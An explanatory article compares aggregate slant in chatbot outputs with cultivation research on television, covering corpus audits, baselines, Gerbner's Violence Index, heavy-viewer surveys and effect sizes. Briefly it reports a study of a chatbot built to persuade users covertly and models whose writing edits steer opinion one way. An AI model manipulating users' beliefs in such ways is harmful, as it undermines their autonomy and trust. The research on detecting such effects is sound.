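# Detecting worldview shifts produced by language model output in aggregate

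## What is a worldview shift that no single response produces?

A worldview shift is a change in what people believe or value. Large language models, the programs that write the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, may cause such a shift even if each reply is accurate, polite and fair. People use these chatbots for advice, summaries, stories and help with their own writing. If thousands of replies lean slightly the same way on some question of value, the people who read them may come to believe or value something different. This kind of shift is much harder to trace than one caused by a speech or an advertisement, because no single text stands out as the cause. Researchers who began studying television's influence on its viewers in the 1970s faced the same difficulty.

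A language model builds a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. Early differences compound, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. In *Exposing the Unsaid*, Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) describe any one answer as a single path through a large number of alternatives. The model's behaviour is the whole distribution of paths. For instance, a model may give female pronouns a higher probability in sentences about nurses and male pronouns in sentences about executives. Safety filters don't flag this, because neither "she" nor "he" is objectionable.

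Some properties of a model's output appear only across many responses. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. A river is a good metaphor, and the repetition is visible only when the answers are compared. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found a pattern closer to a question of value. They had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. Each story seems to concern a particular person in a particular place, but reading them together shows that most share a plot in which someone who lives in or returns to a small town settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organising a community event.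 In one of the stories for Ghana, the young people have drifted off to their smartphones and the city, and a festival with traditional dances brings the village back to life.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model writes 10,000 stories about a young hero who could leave their home town or stay. The hero stays in 60% of them, compared with 50% of comparable stories by human authors. Staying is a reasonable ending, so an editor who checked the stories one by one would approve all 10,000.

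The editor would also learn almost nothing about the model from any one story. The model is only 0.60/0.50 = 1.2 times as likely as a human author to write a story in which the hero stays. Counting across many stories gives much stronger evidence. If the true rate were 50%, the share in a sample of 10,000 independent stories would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point. The observed gap of ten points is 20 standard errors, and chance rarely produces a gap of more than two or three. With 100 stories the standard error would be five points, so the same gap would be only two standard errors, which is borderline.

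The figure of 20 standard errors assumes that the stories are independent and that the human figure is exact. Stories that share a prompt tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 of them carry less information than 10,000 independent stories. If the human figure came from a separate sample of 10,000 human stories, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points and the gap would be about 14 standard errors.

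A gap of twenty standard errors is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small. To judge how large a difference or an association is, the evaluator needs an effect size. Researchers usually report it as a correlation (r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association) or in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely individual cases spread around their average. For a yes-or-no outcome with an even split, the SD is 0.5, so the ten-point gap is 0.2 SD. More stories would raise the number of standard errors but would not change the effect size of 0.2 SD.

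The ten points are the model's slant, which is the average lean of a set of outputs on a stated value question, relative to a stated baseline. The baseline is whatever the evaluator compares the outputs with, such as human texts, real-world figures or an earlier version of the model. The same 10,000 stories would lean ten points towards leaving if the baseline were real young people and 70% of them stayed in their home towns. Drift is a change in slant over time or between versions, for example if the next version keeps the hero at home in 65% of stories. A slant can last for years without drift, and drift can remove a slant as well as create one. Both terms describe the model's outputs. A worldview shift is a change in readers, and would occur if people who read such stories came to think better of staying at home than they otherwise would have.

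Most automatic checks on model output are per-output classifiers, which are programs or AI models that label each response as acceptable or not without seeing the others. Such a classifier would do what the editor did. An evaluator who wants the count can have an AI judge record whether the hero stays in each story. An AI judge is a language model that scores or labels the outputs of the model under test. The judge still reads one story at a time, but the evaluator adds up its labels and compares the total with a baseline. This makes the exercise a corpus-level audit, an evaluation whose result is a property of a large set of outputs.

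Real studies often lack the baseline assumed in the invented one. Rettberg and Wigers's dataset contains only AI stories, so it shows that the plot recurs but not how much rarer it is among human authors. The evidence on the river metaphor has the same gap. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind" whose answers converge. Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that the models' answers are concentrated, but they reply that nobody collected the human answers that would show how unusual this is. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) adds that a model's favourite answer may be specific to one wording of a question, and that evaluators should check whether it stays the same when the question is reworded.

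Some recent work on fiction does compare model output with human texts. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) found that stories from four models contain more space as characters perceive it, and less space in which they act, than stories by human authors. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that model stories have more "closed" characters, whose development is complete when the story ends, than human stories from two Reddit forums. Both are measurable differences from human writing that a reader of one story would have no reason to notice, but neither is a slant, because neither concerns a value question.

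### How text can lean without arguing

None of the invented stories argues for staying at home. A text can be slanted without making an argument, perhaps most often through what it mentions. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a study in which Princeton researchers had 160 American users ask ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the 2026 midterms. Two AI judges from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). When users asked for voting advice, the judges found that only 2 of 576 answers made an outright recommendation. The partisan differences between answers seemed to come from emphasis, since sources and tone hardly differed. These results are preliminary.

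Omission is harder to see because the text contains nothing to object to. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected Americans' opinions on public questions, asked them whether they thought most people disagreed with them, and had models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time. Every model's summaries represented people who thought they were in the minority less well than everyone else. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) raises the same problem for debates, where a summary can leave out a speaker entirely, and points out that the standard measures of summary quality do not detect this.

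Word choice can change a text's framing without changing its facts. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested four older models and found that summaries changed the framing of the original, for example from neutral to negative, in roughly 15% of cases for most models and 34.5% for one. In the news interviews among the source texts, shifts from neutral to negative were about as common as shifts from negative to neutral, so the average lean may have been small even though many individual summaries changed the framing. The invented stories are the reverse case, since nothing is wrong with any of them but their average lean is clear.

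Models also make default assumptions, filling in details the user has not specified. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, a university news article about a review of the research, reports that models often answer questions in other languages with American holidays or English-language films as examples. Numerical estimates can be biased too. *Value Leakage* (2026) tests for this by asking a model to estimate a quantity and telling it that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it falls on the other. Any one estimate looks like an ordinary guess, so the evaluator can detect a bias only by swapping the two causes and comparing repeated answers.

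The last route is through AI edits to users' own writing. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who drafts a post saying that AI "might be a useful tool" in education and clicks a button to improve it. The new version begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI", and the user prefers it and publishes it. When they tested real models, the edits leaned consistently in one direction on contested topics, even when the models were instructed to preserve the meaning. Human review may not remove the effect. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that readers formed different impressions of writers from AI-assisted text than from text the writers produced themselves, even though the writers had edited and approved the AI-assisted version.

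### Slant, exposure and belief change

People who worry about worldview shifts from language models tend to treat three claims as one: that the outputs have a slant, that people are exposed to it, and that their beliefs change. The headline of the USC Dornsife article includes the words "it may be shaping your worldview", but most of its findings are about what models write. Each claim needs its own evidence, and evidence for one is at most a reason to investigate the next.

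An evaluator can show a slant with outputs and a baseline, without human subjects. Exposure depends on who asks for what, since a slant in stories or election answers reaches only the people who read them. The number of people who read AI answers about elections is uncertain. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the wording, and another in which 65% came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Users also see different answers. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party, on average. An auditor who averaged over Democrats and Republicans could find almost no movement, because the two shifts would largely offset each other, even though each group was reading answers tilted towards its own party.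 People who never use a chatbot are also exposed when they read a post that one has edited.

Belief change can only be measured in people, ideally by randomly assigning them to different models and asking for their views afterwards. The result can't be assumed in advance. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a shift of just 0.034 SD from a chatbot they had built to argue covertly against its users. But *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a temporary change in people's value priorities after conversations with a model that had no persuasive aim.

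People often cite weaker evidence for a worldview shift than a measured change in beliefs. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an analysis of 740,000 hours of recorded speech in which words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", became more common after ChatGPT's release. This is decent evidence that people pick up the vocabulary, but they can do that without changing their opinions. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues that an update to a widely used model could move beliefs in one direction across a whole population. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure such a shift.

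Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tests the links separately. Spiro gave 568 forecasting questions with known answers to three models from different companies. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, and their errors were strongly correlated (r = 0.77 on average), so the models shared a bias. To see whether people had absorbed it, Spiro took 179 questions that were open on a forecasting site both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved in the models' direction, but both the forecasts and the models' answers were also moving towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, no significant influence remained. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters were unusually skilled. The third link, from the models' bias to people's beliefs, is therefore neither proven nor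 ruled out in this setting.

### Why scale matters

A columnist with a slant is one of many, and others lean other ways, whereas a very large number of people use the same few chatbots. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI's method can count one person more than once.

Averaging many sources tends to cancel their errors if the errors are independent, but if they are correlated, part of the error remains however many sources one consults. N sources whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.679 between the errors of forecasters that ran on the same model. By the formula, ten of these forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent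 ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 1.5.

Switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Overlapping training data is a likely reason, since developers all draw heavily on the public internet. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the similar leanings they found across model families.

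Any claim that models agree too much rests on an assumption about how independent models would behave, and on which models and questions the researcher includes, as Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and even models with nothing in common would agree on those more than a third of the time.

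## How did television researchers measure the influence of a whole body of programmes?

George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, began studying violence on American television in 1967 for a national commission. Most research at the time asked whether violent programmes made viewers aggressive. Gerbner suspected instead that they gave people who watched a lot of television an exaggerated idea of how violent the world is. The study grew into the Cultural Indicators project. By the mid-1990s, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, researchers had published more than 300 studies connected with the project, on subjects from sex roles to the environment.

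The project combined three kinds of research. Institutional process analysis is the study of the companies that make and distribute programmes. Message system analysis is the systematic coding of a large sample of a medium's content, the television counterpart of a corpus-level audit. Cultivation analysis compares the beliefs of people with high and low exposure to the medium to see whether those beliefs match its content.

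Institutional process analysis gives a reason to treat thousands of programmes as one body. According to *Cultivation Theory* (Callanan and Rosenberger, 2017), private companies ran American television for profit, so they aimed their programmes at the largest audience, the white middle class, and the programmes came out much alike. The industry has become more concentrated since Gerbner began his research. Fifty companies produced 90% of American media in 1983, and six did in 2011.

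### Counting violence

Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) describe their coding procedure in detail in *Violence Profile No. 11*. Each year, usually in autumn, the team videotaped a week of the drama, including films and cartoons, that the three national networks broadcast in the evenings and on weekend mornings. By 1979 they had analysed 1,674 programmes. To check whether one week could represent a year, early in the project they drew a second sample of 365 programmes, one for each day. It did not differ significantly from the one-week samples in its mix of networks, formats, programme types or tone.

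Coders counted an incident as violent if someone used physical force to hurt or kill, or credibly threatened to, which excluded insults and idle threats. They also counted cartoon slapstick, as well as accidents and natural disasters, on the grounds that a scriptwriter had chosen who would get hurt.

The 12 to 16 coders trained for about four weeks and worked in pairs, and two pairs coded each programme independently. To check that the pairs were recording the programmes and not their own opinions, the team calculated a coefficient of agreement:

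1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For example, if two pairs disagreed about 10% of the characters, and random coding would have produced disagreement about 40%, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75. The raw agreement rate of 90% would overstate the coders' reliability, because random coding would also produce 60% agreement. For the items that measured violence, the coefficients ranged from 0.65 to 0.86.

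The team then combined five of these measures into a Violence Index:

VI = %P + 2(R/P) + 2(R/H) + %V + %K

Here %P is the percentage of programmes with any violence, R/P and R/H are the numbers of violent episodes per programme and per hour, %V is the percentage of major characters who commit or suffer violence, and %K is the percentage who kill or die by violence. The 1979 values were 81.0, 5.0, 8.1, 62.7 and about 4, which give an index of 174. Weekend children's programmes scored 210 and evening programmes 153, even though no major character in the children's programmes killed anyone or died.

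Critics objected that the index added unlike things together with arbitrary weights. Gerbner and colleagues replied that the five measures rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when items vary consistently, was 0.89 for evening programmes and 0.66 for weekend programmes. This is a reasonable defence of the index as a stable measure of content, but it does not show whether viewers respond to what the index measures.

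The coders also recorded who hurt whom, which is closer to a study of slant. In evening drama, older men were slightly more likely to commit violence than to suffer it, while for every older woman who hurt somebody, six were victims. A viewer could not see this imbalance in a single murder mystery with an elderly victim. Gerbner and colleagues held that television's message lay in such "aggregate patterns of casting, characterization, and fate", and that large communities absorbed it regardless of what any one viewer watched.

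### The television answer and the real-world answer

The team turned its counts into survey questions to look for the same patterns in people's beliefs. In a well-known question from 1978, the interviewer asks whether the respondent's chances of being involved in some kind of violence in any given week are about 1 in 10 or about 1 in 100. The higher figure is the "television answer" because it is closer to life on television, and the lower one is the real-world answer. The questions do not mention television, and respondents need not know where their ideas came from.

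Potter points out in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, a 1994 critique of the field's methods, that both answers are wrong. The television answer of 10% is at most a third of the actual figure for the programmes, in which 30% of all characters and 64% of major characters were involved in violence. The real-world answer of 1% is about three times the US rate of 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people, which Gerbner's team took from official statistics.

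The time periods don't match either. The figure of 0.32 per 100 appears to be a yearly rate, but the question is about a week, for which the rate would be about 1 in 16,000. Gerbner and colleagues also cite a victim survey with a much higher rate of 3.3 per 100, or about 1 in 1,600 per week. Some violence isn't counted as a crime in either source, so the true chance of being "involved in some kind of violence" is higher by an unknown amount. The television percentages describe what happens to a character in one story, however much time the story covers.

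A question with two wrong answers can still show whether heavy viewers tend to choose the higher one. Their answers are poor evidence that television has misled them, because people who choose 1 in 100 are probably overestimating the danger too. Potter prefers to let respondents give their own figure, although he concedes that many may find this difficult and that nobody had established which format works better.

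The wording of the questions also matters. Gerbner and colleagues give their 1979 question in two forms, one about the respondent's own chances of being involved in violence and one about how many people out of 100 are involved in it. A person could easily think the country is dangerous but their own street is safe. Potter cites an experiment in which Ogles and Sparks asked people how afraid they were of becoming a victim of each of 16 crimes, and then how likely they thought that was. Almost 80% of the variation in the fear ratings was unrelated to the likelihood ratings, and television viewing was associated mainly with fear.

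First-order measures in cultivation research are people's estimates of real-world quantities, such as a crime rate or the proportion of women who are doctors. Second-order measures cover more general beliefs, attitudes, feelings and values. The best known second-order measure is the Mean World Index, which combines three questions: whether most people would take advantage of you if they could, whether you can't be too careful in dealing with people, and whether people mostly look out for themselves.

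For a first-order question, researchers can get the television answer by coding programme content and the real answer from official statistics. Second-order beliefs, such as how far people deserve to be trusted, are harder to study because no official statistic records the real answer. The television answer also depends on the researcher's judgement that frequent violence conveys that people should be mistrusted. Worldview shifts mostly concern second-order beliefs, so anyone who studies them in chatbot users faces both difficulties.

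### Comparing heavy and light viewers

A heavy-viewer design is a survey comparison of people who watch a lot of television with people who watch little. Gerbner's team summarised the result as a cultivation differential:

cultivation differential = % of heavy viewers who give the television answer − % of light viewers who give it

In a 1979 national survey, 98% of heavy viewers and 94% of light viewers agreed that crime was rising, a differential of +4 percentage points. The survey had about 5,700 respondents. If they were a simple random sample, the difference would be about six standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But nearly everyone in both groups agreed, and with light viewers already at 94%, the differential couldn't have exceeded +6.

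A differential can also arise without any influence from television. Suppose that 60% of people on low incomes and 30% of people on high incomes are afraid to walk alone at night, regardless of how much they watch. If 70% of heavy viewers but only 30% of light viewers have low incomes, then 51% of heavy viewers and 39% of light viewers will be afraid, a differential of +12 that is due entirely to income.

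Gerbner's team knew this and compared heavy and light viewers who were similar in age, education, income and other characteristics. At first they mostly controlled for these one at a time. They acknowledge that this isn't enough, because each characteristic may explain only part of an association that all of them together explain fully. In their own data, for example, the correlation between viewing and anomie, a feeling of alienation from society, was 0.06 among people who had finished high school but not gone to college. No single control reduced it below 0.03, but all eight together reduced it to 0.01.

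In 1980, Michael Hughes ("The Fruits of Cultivation Analysis") and Paul Hirsch ("The 'Scary World' of the Nonviewer and Other Anomalies") each reanalysed the national surveys that Gerbner's team had used. When they applied several controls together, much of the association between viewing and outlook disappeared. Gerbner and colleagues, who had seen Hughes's paper before publication, conceded that the overall association between viewing and anomie seemed to vanish.

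Some associations with viewing remained after controls. The team combined the answers to five questions about crime and danger in the 1979 survey into an additive index. The index's correlation with viewing was 0.16, and it fell only to 0.10 with seven controls at once. Potter notes that most of the researchers who used controls reported similarly modest reductions. The remaining correlation is small, since it means that viewing accounts for 1% of the variation in the index. The next section covers how much an effect of that size matters.

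Controls also account only for what a survey has measured. In a 1979 study in Toronto, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found that heavy viewers were more afraid of crime than light viewers, but also tended to live in areas with more crime. Once they controlled for neighbourhood crime, which the national surveys had not measured, viewing no longer predicted fear across the whole sample.

### Mainstreaming and resonance

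Gerbner and colleagues answered Hughes by looking at subgroups separately. The association between viewing and anomie vanished overall, but among people with some college education it was 0.14 and stayed there with all the controls applied. Among people who hadn't finished high school, it was close to zero. The less educated were already more alienated, so education made less difference to outlook among heavy viewers than among light viewers. The team called this convergence mainstreaming. They argued that heavy viewing draws groups with otherwise different views of the world towards a common outlook.

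They found the pattern in several places. On the question about the chances of violence, 84% of low-income respondents gave the television answer whether they watched a little or a lot. Among people with higher incomes, only 62% of light viewers gave it, but heavy viewers came close to the low-income figure. On the Mean World Index, white heavy viewers were more mistrustful than white light viewers. Non-white respondents were more mistrustful on average, but among them heavy viewing went with slightly less mistrust (r = −0.10).

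Gerbner and colleagues replied to Doob and Macdonald with a second idea, resonance. In Toronto, the link between viewing and fear had held up among people in high-crime parts of the city. Gerbner's team argued that these viewers received a "double dose", because the violence on the screen matched what they saw around them. To test this, the team used income as a stand-in for neighbourhood crime. The correlation between viewing and the index of danger was 0.26 among city dwellers with low incomes and 0.05 among those with high incomes. With controls, these correlations fell to 0.13 and zero.

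Another of their examples is the false statement that elderly people are more likely than any other age group to be victims of violent crime. The cultivation differential was −3 for respondents under 30, +4 for the middle-aged and +13 for those over 55. A story about an elderly victim plausibly makes more of an impression on an elderly viewer.

Both ideas are plausible, but together they made the theory harder to refute. Before 1980, a group in which heavy viewers were less fearful than light viewers would have counted against it. Gerbner and colleagues now wrote that negative associations, as well as positive ones, "can be taken as evidence of cultivation". Convergence between groups counts as mainstreaming, and divergence counts as resonance if it occurs because the most fearful group has the strongest association. Little would count against the theory except finding no association in any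 group.

The results for low-income respondents illustrate the difficulty. On the single question about the chances of violence, there was no association among them, which is part of the case for mainstreaming. On the five-question index from the same survey, there was a strong association among those who live in cities, which is the case for resonance. Both processes may be at work, but a researcher could not have predicted from the theory which one to expect.

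Looking at many subgroups makes the problem worse. If viewing had no effect and a researcher tested 20 independent groups at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of finding at least one significant positive association would be about 40%, or 64% if negative associations also counted. Real subgroups overlap, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Potter's main complaint is that researchers invoke mainstreaming after they have seen the results. He finds it especially hard to believe for non-white viewers, because a very violent television world would have to make them less mistrustful. Potter gives 0.23 as the association between viewing and mistrust among whites, but in the 1980 report that figure is the correlation between race and mistrust, so the contrast between the two groups of viewers was smaller than he suggests. A ceiling effect could also explain some of the convergence.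 When 84% of a group's light viewers already give the television answer, its heavy viewers have little room to give it more often. Gerbner and colleagues mention this effect but prefer mainstreaming as the explanation.

Mainstreaming can still be tested, because it implies that the gap between two groups should be narrower among heavy viewers than among light viewers, and a study could fail to find that. For a fair test, the researcher would have to name the groups in advance, use the programmes to establish where the mainstream lies, and choose questions on which both groups' answers could shift. Following the same people over time is better still. Gerbner's team did this with New Jersey schoolchildren and found that, among boys who began with little fear of violence, those who watched more became more afraid, while among boys who began fearful, those who watched more became less afraid.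 This is more convincing than a comparison of subgroups in a single survey, although it seems to rest on only about 70 boys.

Daniel Romer considers mainstreaming one of the most important features of cultivation theory, and thinks cultivation researchers have yet to appreciate it fully. His response to the theory's fiftieth anniversary appears with those of other scholars in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Cumulative Exposure*.

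### Who is a heavy viewer?

All of these comparisons depend on knowing how much television people watch. According to Potter, cultivation researchers had always asked people about their viewing and never observed it directly. They usually asked how many hours of television people watch on an average day. Others used checklists of programmes, diaries or scales from "never" to "almost always", and the methods don't agree well. When Hawkins and Pingree had the same people fill in a diary and rate how often they watched various kinds of programme, the two measures were weakly and inconsistently related for every kind except cartoons, where the correlation was still only 0.46.

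Random errors of this kind usually make an association look weaker than it is, but errors that affect both measures in the same way can make an association appear where none exists. Potter cites evidence from Rubin, Perse and Taylor (1988) that people who give high estimates of their viewing may also give high estimates on the cultivation questions. People who tend to name large numbers would then look like heavy viewers with an exaggerated fear of crime, even if television had no effect on them.

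Researchers usually sorted people into light, medium and heavy viewers by hours watched, but they drew the lines in different places. Heavy viewing began at six hours a day in one of Gerbner's analyses from 1978, at four in Morgan (1986) and at three in Volgy and Schwarz (1980). Ogles and Sparks (1989) classed people who watched 20 hours a week or more as "excessive" viewers. That threshold is just under three hours a day, which is medium viewing by Morgan's standard.

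Hirsch objected to this in his 1980 reanalysis. Gerbner and colleagues replied in 1981 that "light" and "heavy" had always been relative terms. They argued that what counts as a lot of television differs between teenagers and pensioners, so no fixed number of hours would suit every sample. Potter accepts that the terms are relative but thinks the reply misses the point. He worries that moving the cut point can change the result, and that readers can't tell whether it has unless researchers report results for several cut points or plot the data.

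Hirsch found that fear did not rise steadily with viewing, so the results can depend a lot on how researchers group viewers. People who watched no television were the most fearful and the most alienated, although on the simplest version of the theory they should have been the least affected. Non-viewers are an unusual group, and whatever keeps them away from television may also explain their outlook. But the usual definition of a light viewer, someone who watches an hour or less, includes them.

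The table below uses invented figures to show the effect. The sample has equal numbers of people who watch 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours of television a day. The shares of these groups who give the television answer are 70%, 50%, 55%, 65%, 65%, 60% and 55% respectively.

| Light viewers | Heavy viewers | Light viewers giving the television answer | Heavy viewers giving it | Cultivation differential |
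|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 hours | 4–6 hours | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 1 hour (non-viewers left out) | 4–6 hours | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 0–2 hours | 6 hours | 58% | 55% | −3 |

The first row follows Morgan's cut points and the last follows Gerbner's from 1978. Depending on the cut points, the same people's answers could support the theory, contradict it or show nothing.

Potter found something similar in real data in a 1991 study. He divided the same viewers into groups in four ways: three groups of equal size, three groups based on standard deviations, five equal groups and nine equal groups. Under most of these groupings, beliefs did not rise or fall consistently from one group to the next, and Potter reports that he could produce virtually any result by moving the cut points. An ordinary correlation on the same data showed the weak positive association found in other studies.

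Potter also tried fitting several simple curves. For three of his four measures, the best predictor was the reciprocal of viewing time, 1 divided by the number of hours. The reciprocal falls quickly at first and then slowly, from 1 to 0.5 between one hour and two, but only from 0.25 to 0.17 between four hours and six. If this is the true shape, most of the difference in beliefs is among people who watch little, and a cutoff at four or six hours is in the wrong place. However, none of the curves explained much of the variation in beliefs, and Potter acknowledges that his sample may have been unusual.

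### What a count leaves out

Horace Newcomb in 1978 and Hughes in 1980 raised the more basic objection that counting violent acts ignores what the acts mean in the story. A typical crime drama begins with a murder and ends with an arrest, so a viewer who has seen several hundred might conclude that the world is dangerous, or that the police catch murderers. Potter thinks this could reverse what some results imply. If television reassures viewers, then a heavy viewer's fearful answer is evidence against television's influence, even though the researcher has labelled it the television answer.

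Gerbner and colleagues agreed that fighting brutality is different from inflicting it, and their coders recorded whether an incident was comic or serious. But the researchers argued that such differences don't change the overall pattern of who gets hurt. Their argument supports using the count to describe television, and the finding about older women doesn't depend on how each story ends. But the argument doesn't establish what viewers learn from the pattern, which was Newcomb's concern.

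Potter suggests that researchers might find out which answers are most common among the heaviest viewers instead of deciding on the television answer in advance. This would be a good way to discover what people take from television, but the same data could not then test whether heavy viewers favour the television answer, because that answer would be defined as whatever they say. A researcher could instead show people a sample of the programmes, ask what kind of world the programmes depict, and use the replies as the television answer in a separate survey.

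A further objection is that viewers don't all watch the same things. McGraw Hill's textbook summary, *Cultivation Analysis*, gives two replies from the theory's defenders. Television's conventions make its content much the same across genres, and most people watch at their usual times rather than choosing particular programmes, so heavy viewers see a bit of everything. Both replies were easier to accept when American viewers had only three networks to choose from.

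### Heavy and light chatbot users

A survey comparing heavy and light chatbot users would be cheap to run, but it would face all of these problems. Exposure should be easier to measure than it was for television, because chatbot companies keep records of conversations. Participants who agreed to share their records would not have to estimate their own use, which would remove the risk of bias from people who give high numbers for everything. Hours would still be a crude measure, because a programmer who spends all day debugging with a chatbot may never see the slanted stories or political answers. The researcher should therefore count conversations on the topic in question.

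Researchers have no good reason to sort people into light and heavy users when the records give exact amounts. They would do better to plot beliefs against use and to choose any cut points before looking at the results. It would also be better to keep people who never use a chatbot separate because, like Hirsch's non-viewers, they may be the least typical people in the sample.

Third variables are harder to deal with. Heavy chatbot users may well differ from light users in age, occupation, education and attitudes to technology, each of which could affect their views on, say, the role of AI in schools. A researcher can control for these together, as Hughes did for television, but can't control for whatever the survey omits. Beliefs may also affect use. In Gerbner's study of schoolchildren, viewing predicted later fear and mistrust, but fear and mistrust also seemed to influence viewing. Similarly,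 someone may turn to a chatbot because they feel isolated. Randomised experiments deal with this problem better than surveys do.

Light chatbot users, like light television viewers, are still exposed, so they can't serve as an unexposed control group. They read AI-edited posts and talk to people who use chatbots more. If a slant has already reached everyone, comparing heavy and light users will understate its effect. The Museum of Broadcast Communications makes the same argument about television, concluding that even small differences between viewers may point to large consequences. That is possible, but a small effect or an uncontrolled third variable could also produce a small difference, and we can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right.

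Gerbner could assume that heavy viewers of any background saw roughly the same programmes. The assumption is weaker for a chatbot that adapts its answers to the user, as ChatGPT did in the Princeton election study. If the adapted answers affected beliefs, heavy users from different parties might shift in opposite directions, and a differential calculated across all parties could be close to zero. A survey would need a sample of the answers each group read.

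That sample should also supply the answers with which survey responses are compared. If the hero stays in their home town in 60% of a model's stories, respondents could give their own estimates of how often young people do so, and the researcher could compare these with the rates in the stories and in life. To ask whether it is better to stay, the researcher would first have to check what readers take the stories to imply, because the 60% would include heroes who regret staying as well as those who are happy they stayed.

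## How large were television's effects, and did television cause them?

Researchers have compared heavy and light viewers for about fifty years, and on average they find a small association between how much television people watch and how closely their beliefs match what it shows. *Television, Continuity, and Change* (2021), a meta-analysis by Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan, pooled 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples and found an overall correlation of r = 0.107. Each sample contributed nine to ten effect sizes on average, and results from the same people tend to resemble each other, so the team used a three-level model, which allows for variation within samples as well as between them.

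The correlation varied fairly little across different groupings of the studies, and it held steady over the decades despite enormous changes in the television industry and its technology. It was stronger for total viewing than for particular genres, as Gerbner's theory implies, although the correlation with total viewing has weakened over time.

Smaller samples gave larger correlations, which suggests that 0.107 may be too high. In a sample of 100 people, a correlation has to be about 0.20 or higher to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.107, a study of that size has less than a one-in-five chance of finding a significant correlation, and any it finds will be nearly double the true value or more. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will exaggerate the association and raise the average. But small studies might also differ from large ones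 in other ways, such as measuring viewing more carefully, so the pattern doesn't prove that journals were selective.

Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, did the same for social media, with 460 effect sizes from 66 samples, and found a correlation of 0.123. Exposure to specific types of content was more strongly associated with beliefs than general use was, the reverse of the pattern for television. This is probably because two heavy users of a social network can see entirely different things, as can two heavy users of a chatbot. The correlations were higher in younger and in Asian samples, and lower when researchers measured active use.

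### What a correlation of 0.107 means

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Since 0.107² = 0.011, differences in viewing account for about 1% of the differences in people's beliefs. This sounds negligible, but the same number looks larger as a difference between groups. If half of a population watches a lot of television and the other half a little, the gap between their average beliefs is

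2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.214 / 0.994 ≈ 0.2 SD

On a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly, about 55% of heavy viewers and 45% of light viewers would give the television answer.

An association of this size is easy to miss. Researchers usually want a study to have 80% power, which is an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the association is real. For a correlation, the number of people required is approximately

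n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. For r = 0.107, z is 0.1074 and the required sample size n is about 680. Halving the correlation would roughly quadruple n.

| Correlation | Share of variation | Gap between two equal groups | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 0.10 SD | 3,140 |
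| 0.107 (television) | 1.1% | 0.22 SD | 680 |
| 0.123 (social media) | 1.5% | 0.25 SD | 520 |
| 0.20 | 4% | 0.41 SD | 190 |

Valkenburg and Peter (2013) point out in *Five Challenges for the Future of Media-Effects Research* that small correlations are common outside media research too. One meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.17 between parents' eating habits and their children's. Another team averaged all the meta-analyses that *Psychological Bulletin* published between 1995 and 2005 and got 0.16. But this comparison doesn't show whether television changes beliefs. Even the correlation between diets doesn't show whether children copy their parents, since it could also arise because families share a kitchen and an income.

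### Two readings of a small effect

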